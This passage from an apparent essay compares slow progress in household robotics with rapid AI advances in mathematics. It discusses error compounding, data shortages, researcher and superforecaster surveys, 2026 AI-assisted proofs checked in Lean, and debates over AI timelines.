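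Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. A towel touches itself and the hand in hundreds of places, and small differences in friction determine which fold slips. Varying the simulation helps only if some of the variations come close to how real towels behave. Goals are also harder to define. A program can easily measure whether a simulated robot has fallen over, but checking whether a kitchen is clean requires a much more detailed standard.

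### How small errors add up

A robot can fail at a chore even if it does almost every step correctly. If a chore has n steps and the robot succeeds at each independently with probability p, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | Success at a chore of 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent |

Even a 98 per cent success rate may not be good enough. A robot that did ten such chores a day would fail at one about every five days. Some failures only waste time, but others break a glass or hurt someone. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine robots in a care home in 2036 that bring coffee to frail residents. A success rate that is fine for moving blocks would be unacceptable there.

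The calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the chore, but people constantly make small mistakes and correct them. Suppose the robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and can retry a failed step once. Its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 per cent, and it completes 95 per cent of its 20-step chores instead of 36 per cent. If it notices only half its failures, it completes 59 per cent. Learning to notice mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to make fewer of them. GPT-6 Astra often struggled to tell whether an action had worked. Retrying also can't fix some mistakes, such as smashing a plate.

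Twenty trials are far too few to show that a robot is reliable enough for household use. A robot with a true success rate of 86 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

### Will more demonstrations be enough?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, argued in 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from videos and demonstrations. He pointed out that AI's successes with speech, images and text relied on decades of work on how to capture and represent each kind of data. Engineers have no comparable body of work for touch. If he is right, companies are collecting enormous amounts of data that leave out touch, the most important part.

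Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to found his own company, also objects that copying demonstrations is a poor way to acquire a world model, an internal ability to predict what actions will lead to. He notes that a teenager, who he thinks has such a model, can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with vast numbers of driving recordings still struggle to match this. The image generator in π0.7 is a simple world model, though LeCun prefers models that predict the important features of a scene instead of whole pictures.

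Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics also doubts that more demonstrations will be enough. His company sells humanoids that carry boxes in warehouses, so his doubts, unlike Brooks's and LeCun's, go against his commercial interest.

Robot-learning companies report steady improvement. After the same kind of further training, Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time on one new robot, compared with 6.7 per cent for the previous version. Ai and colleagues also tested whether varied data help by removing the most varied fifth of their recordings. This made π0.7 considerably worse at new short tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. This is good evidence that the model learns something general from varied data and does not only memorise particular tasks.

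Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes early use outside the laboratory, though the company wrote that real-world applications "are not easy". One customer's robot smoothed the edges of parts for its own assembly after the customer spent four days improving the model. Another customer's driverless loader filled a dump truck in Utah. Each customer collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next. The method seems to work for one job at a time, but a household robot cannot have an engineering team for every chore.

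Investors are more confident. Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that Physical Intelligence was in talks in October 2026 that would value it at about $20 billion, although it had no revenue. Expectations can also change quickly. In August The Economist thought a commercial market for humanoids was unlikely to emerge this decade. By 26 November its briefing *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) expected them "sooner than you think" and suggested that their first destination might be the home.

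GPT-6 Astra's results complicate the argument for both sides. On most tests it used the same demonstrations that specialised robot models train on, and it often outperformed them. Knowledge from other sources can apparently help a model learn more from robot data, so comparing 15 trillion tokens with a million episodes may exaggerate the shortage of robot data. But the model had only moderate success on the one test without demonstrations, and its remaining weaknesses included handling cloth and making precise contact, as Brooks would expect. More data will probably keep making robots better at unfamiliar tasks, but there is much less evidence that it will make them 99.9 per cent reliable at each step, and even the best current results are far below that.

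### Why running is easier than laundry

A sprinting robot has to coordinate dozens of joints, but the track and the finish line don't change. Robots are much slower on less predictable ground. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that the winner of the 400-metre obstacle race at the Beijing games took 4 minutes 11 seconds. That is more than six times the record for the flat race.

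Motors and cameras are well suited to the fast reactions that table tennis requires. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. Nine numbers describe the ball well enough to predict its flight, three each for its position, velocity and spin. Describing a crumpled shirt even roughly, as 1,000 connected points, takes 3,000 numbers for their positions alone, and the cameras cannot see most of the points because other parts of the shirt cover them.

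Sports also measure a robot by its best performance. A sprinter that falls in nine races out of ten can still hold the record. Superman, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, reached 12.66 metres a second five days before the opening ceremony in Beijing. That was faster than Bolt's top speed, but the robot then crashed into a wall. A household robot that crashed into walls would be useless, however fast it was.

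These results are a reason to be careful when comparing robots with animals. A cheetah can run 100 metres in about six seconds, but that doesn't make it more intelligent than a human sprinter. An animal's ability to run well is still evidence of many other abilities, because an animal that could only run would starve. A robot's designers can supply electricity, choose the track and carry the robot away afterwards, so its speed is not evidence that it can do anything else.

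Laundry is not a fair test of whether a robot has reached ant level, since ants cannot fold shirts. An ant's mistakes also matter less than a household robot's. If an ant drops a seed, it can pick the seed up again, and the colony survives even if the ant does not. But an ant can keep going in a place that nobody has prepared for it. π0.7 has about 5 billion adjustable values, 20 times a high estimate of the number of synapses in an ant's brain, yet it still needs people to set up its tasks and rescue it when it gets stuck.

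## Where AI advanced faster than expected

Household robots are behind schedule, but AI has reached some goals in mathematics and writing years or decades before most researchers expected. Surveys of AI researchers include both forecasts that were too early and forecasts that were too late, because they covered many different tasks.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. For each of 32 tasks, at least 24 of them estimated when AI would be able to do it, and the paper combines their estimates to find the year by which they collectively gave AI an even chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers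 to similar questions in autumn 2023.

| Survey | Task | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
| 2016 | Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About 2023 |
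| 2016 | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, using a two-legged robot | 2028 | Not yet due |
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| 2016 | Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | Proofs reached this level in 2026 |
| 2023 | Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not yet due |
| 2023 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 |

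In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The highest student score that year was 90.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the order almost backwards. They expected laundry first, then essays, the race, the Putnam and finally new theorems. So far, AI has missed the forecast date only for laundry. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 16 researchers still gave AI only a 58 per cent chance, on average, of folding laundry within ten years. The race forecast may prove slightly too cautious, since robots have already run 100 and 400 metres faster than any person.

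Respondents to the 2023 survey also named an existing job they thought would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 responses, and jobs in the natural and social sciences, with 77. Many AI researchers apparently expected work like their own to be automated later than most other kinds.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem by 2050, 27 years away, and it took about three. They overestimated the wait roughly ninefold, a larger error than Simon's fourfold underestimate for chess. But one miss doesn't show that a group forecasts badly in general, and their forecast left some chance of a much earlier date.

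### Forecasting contests

Professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on several benchmarks. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from American high-school competitions, and the best program at the time solved about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the second figure was surprisingly high. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent, close to what they had forecast for June 2025. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but were slightly too optimistic about how well programs would recognise images altered to fool them.

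In a larger tournament in 2022, both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, also underestimated AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

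The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal there in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautioned that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

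Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The median forecast was 12.6 points too low for simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts whether AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024)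 was December 2035 as of June 2026. That question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and the proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. This comes close to meeting the 2023 survey's condition that AI solve such a problem "without more input from humans".

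On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of links. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. So for some problems, accepting an approximate answer avoids the combinatorial explosion only up to a precise level of accuracy.

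On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far off that estimate can be. For primes below a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion, and the hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000.

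MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, mathematicians could also solve the problem without AI, and forecasters had overestimated its difficulty as well as underestimating AI.

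Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unsolved question of whether P = NP. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent of an n-by-n grid, one multiplies together n numbers, one from each row and column, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted instead of added. Both definitions involve n! products, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-by-20 grid, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of such a grid in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that any method of calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

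### What Mitchell considered out of reach

In 2021 Mitchell considered charades much harder for AI than Go, because it takes acting and linguistic skills and theory of mind (understanding what other people think), which were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". She was describing AI at the time, not making a forecast, but she also listed carrying on a conversation, along with walking down a crowded pavement, among the hardest challenges for machines. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later, and by 2025 a language model could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation.

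AI now has the language skills needed for charades. It does well on most kinds of question about what people are thinking, but poorly on some. No robot maker can yet build a body that could act out a film title in someone's living room.

Mitchell was right to list "solving complex mathematical problems" among the tasks that had proved relatively easier for machines, and the proofs of 2026 fit her account better than they fit the surveys.

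### What the fast-moving fields have in common

Mathematics and programming have three advantages over housework as tasks for AI. People have written a great deal about them, a computer can check many of the answers, and neither requires a robot body.

For proofs, the checking program is usually Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules and from earlier results, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI wrote out its Navier–Stokes results in full in Lean. People still have to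 check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

Automatic checking helps in several ways:

- **Training.** A model can attempt millions of problems, and developers can reward the attempts that pass, so they do not need a person to demonstrate each solution.
- **Repeated attempts.** If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 tries, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 3,000. Mathematicians need to prove a theorem only once, but a household robot has to succeed nearly every time.
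- **Long arguments.** The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. Lean points out the faulty lines, so the model can correct them.

AI systems that don't need a body can also easily do more work at once. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did a hundred years' worth of work on the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. For robots to get that much practice at housework as quickly would require 10,000 machines and a place for each to work.

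A field can advance quickly without all three advantages. No program can reliably judge a history essay, but language models learned to write good ones because they had so much text to learn from. Running requires a body, but engineers can simulate and measure it far more easily than doing laundry. Needing a body seems to matter mainly because it makes examples and feedback hard to get.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. For example, Lean confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, but no program can check whether an explanation is clear. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to over 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in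 Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Williams suggests that AI could go on solving the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

The size of this gap is uncertain because open-ended work is hard to measure. If a model's wedding plans improved by a third, no benchmark would show it. AI's progress in conversation and essay writing also shows that some open-ended tasks are within its reach.

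### How the explanations of past failure fit

If an explanation of AI's earlier failures is right, people who relied on it should also have been able to anticipate these successes.

| Explanation | What a believer would have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion | Programs cannot search for long proofs | AI found long proofs |
| Skills people use without noticing | Mathematics comes before laundry and conversation | Right about laundry, wrong about conversation |
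| Misleading names, demonstrations and funding | Forecasts are too optimistic | Many were too pessimistic |
| Weak computers | All fields speed up as computers improve | Only some did |
| No body | AI cannot match people at abstract reasoning | It proved famous conjectures |
| Too little data | Fields with plenty of text advance first | They did |

A shortage of data is the explanation that fits best, though this is easy to say in hindsight. It is incomplete, because nobody had written down how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Where a computer can check answers, a model can generate new examples and keep learning after the human ones run out.

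Better computers were probably necessary too. Researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey estimated how much halving each of several inputs would have slowed AI progress over the previous decade. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most. But computers became cheaper for roboticists as well, so this can't explain why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in housework.

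*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* suggested in 2021 that machine learning researchers had already absorbed Moravec's paradox. The surveys are evidence against this, since researchers who had absorbed the paradox would hardly have expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best mathematics students.

Hype is a poor explanation for forecasts that were too pessimistic, though it may have contributed indirectly if forecasters who remembered earlier disappointments overcorrected. The surveys did not cover this, so it remains a guess.

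### Should past optimism count against current forecasts?

The 2016 survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave a much shorter forecast. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a 10 per cent chance that machines would meet that survey's similar standard by 2027.

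A sceptic can point out that human-level AI has seemed close many times since the 1950s, and that well-known recent forecasts have done badly. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most publicised predictions, and five is a very small sample.

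Forecasts of human-level AI also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. It's hard to have much confidence in a forecast of a particular year when wording alone can move it by decades.

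A counterargument is that the most recent mistaken forecasts about AI mostly underestimated its progress. Anyone who had discounted forecasts about mathematics because Simon had been too optimistic would have made them less accurate. Early forecasters also had few measurements to go on, while the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That evidence is limited, but it is better than a few impressive programs.

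The historical record alone can't settle the matter. If something has not happened in n years, a standard rule of thumb puts its chance of happening in the next year at 1/(n + 2). Human-level AI had not arrived in the 70 years after the Dartmouth workshop, so its chance in the following year would be 1 in 72. But the same rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis, after 166 years, a 1 in 168 chance of being solved in 2026. The rule doesn't account for changes in the available methods. It is still a useful warning, because it would have been right about the Riemann hypothesis in all the earlier years.

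Earlier forecasts about AI were too optimistic, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do every job, because that includes the tasks that will take longest to automate, such as wiring a house. It is a weaker reason to doubt a forecast about AI research, which is done mostly on computers and has many results that a program can measure. The better objection to the 2027 date is that researchers also have to decide which questions are worth studying and what an unexpected result means. No program can check those decisions, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon make them as well as the best researchers do.
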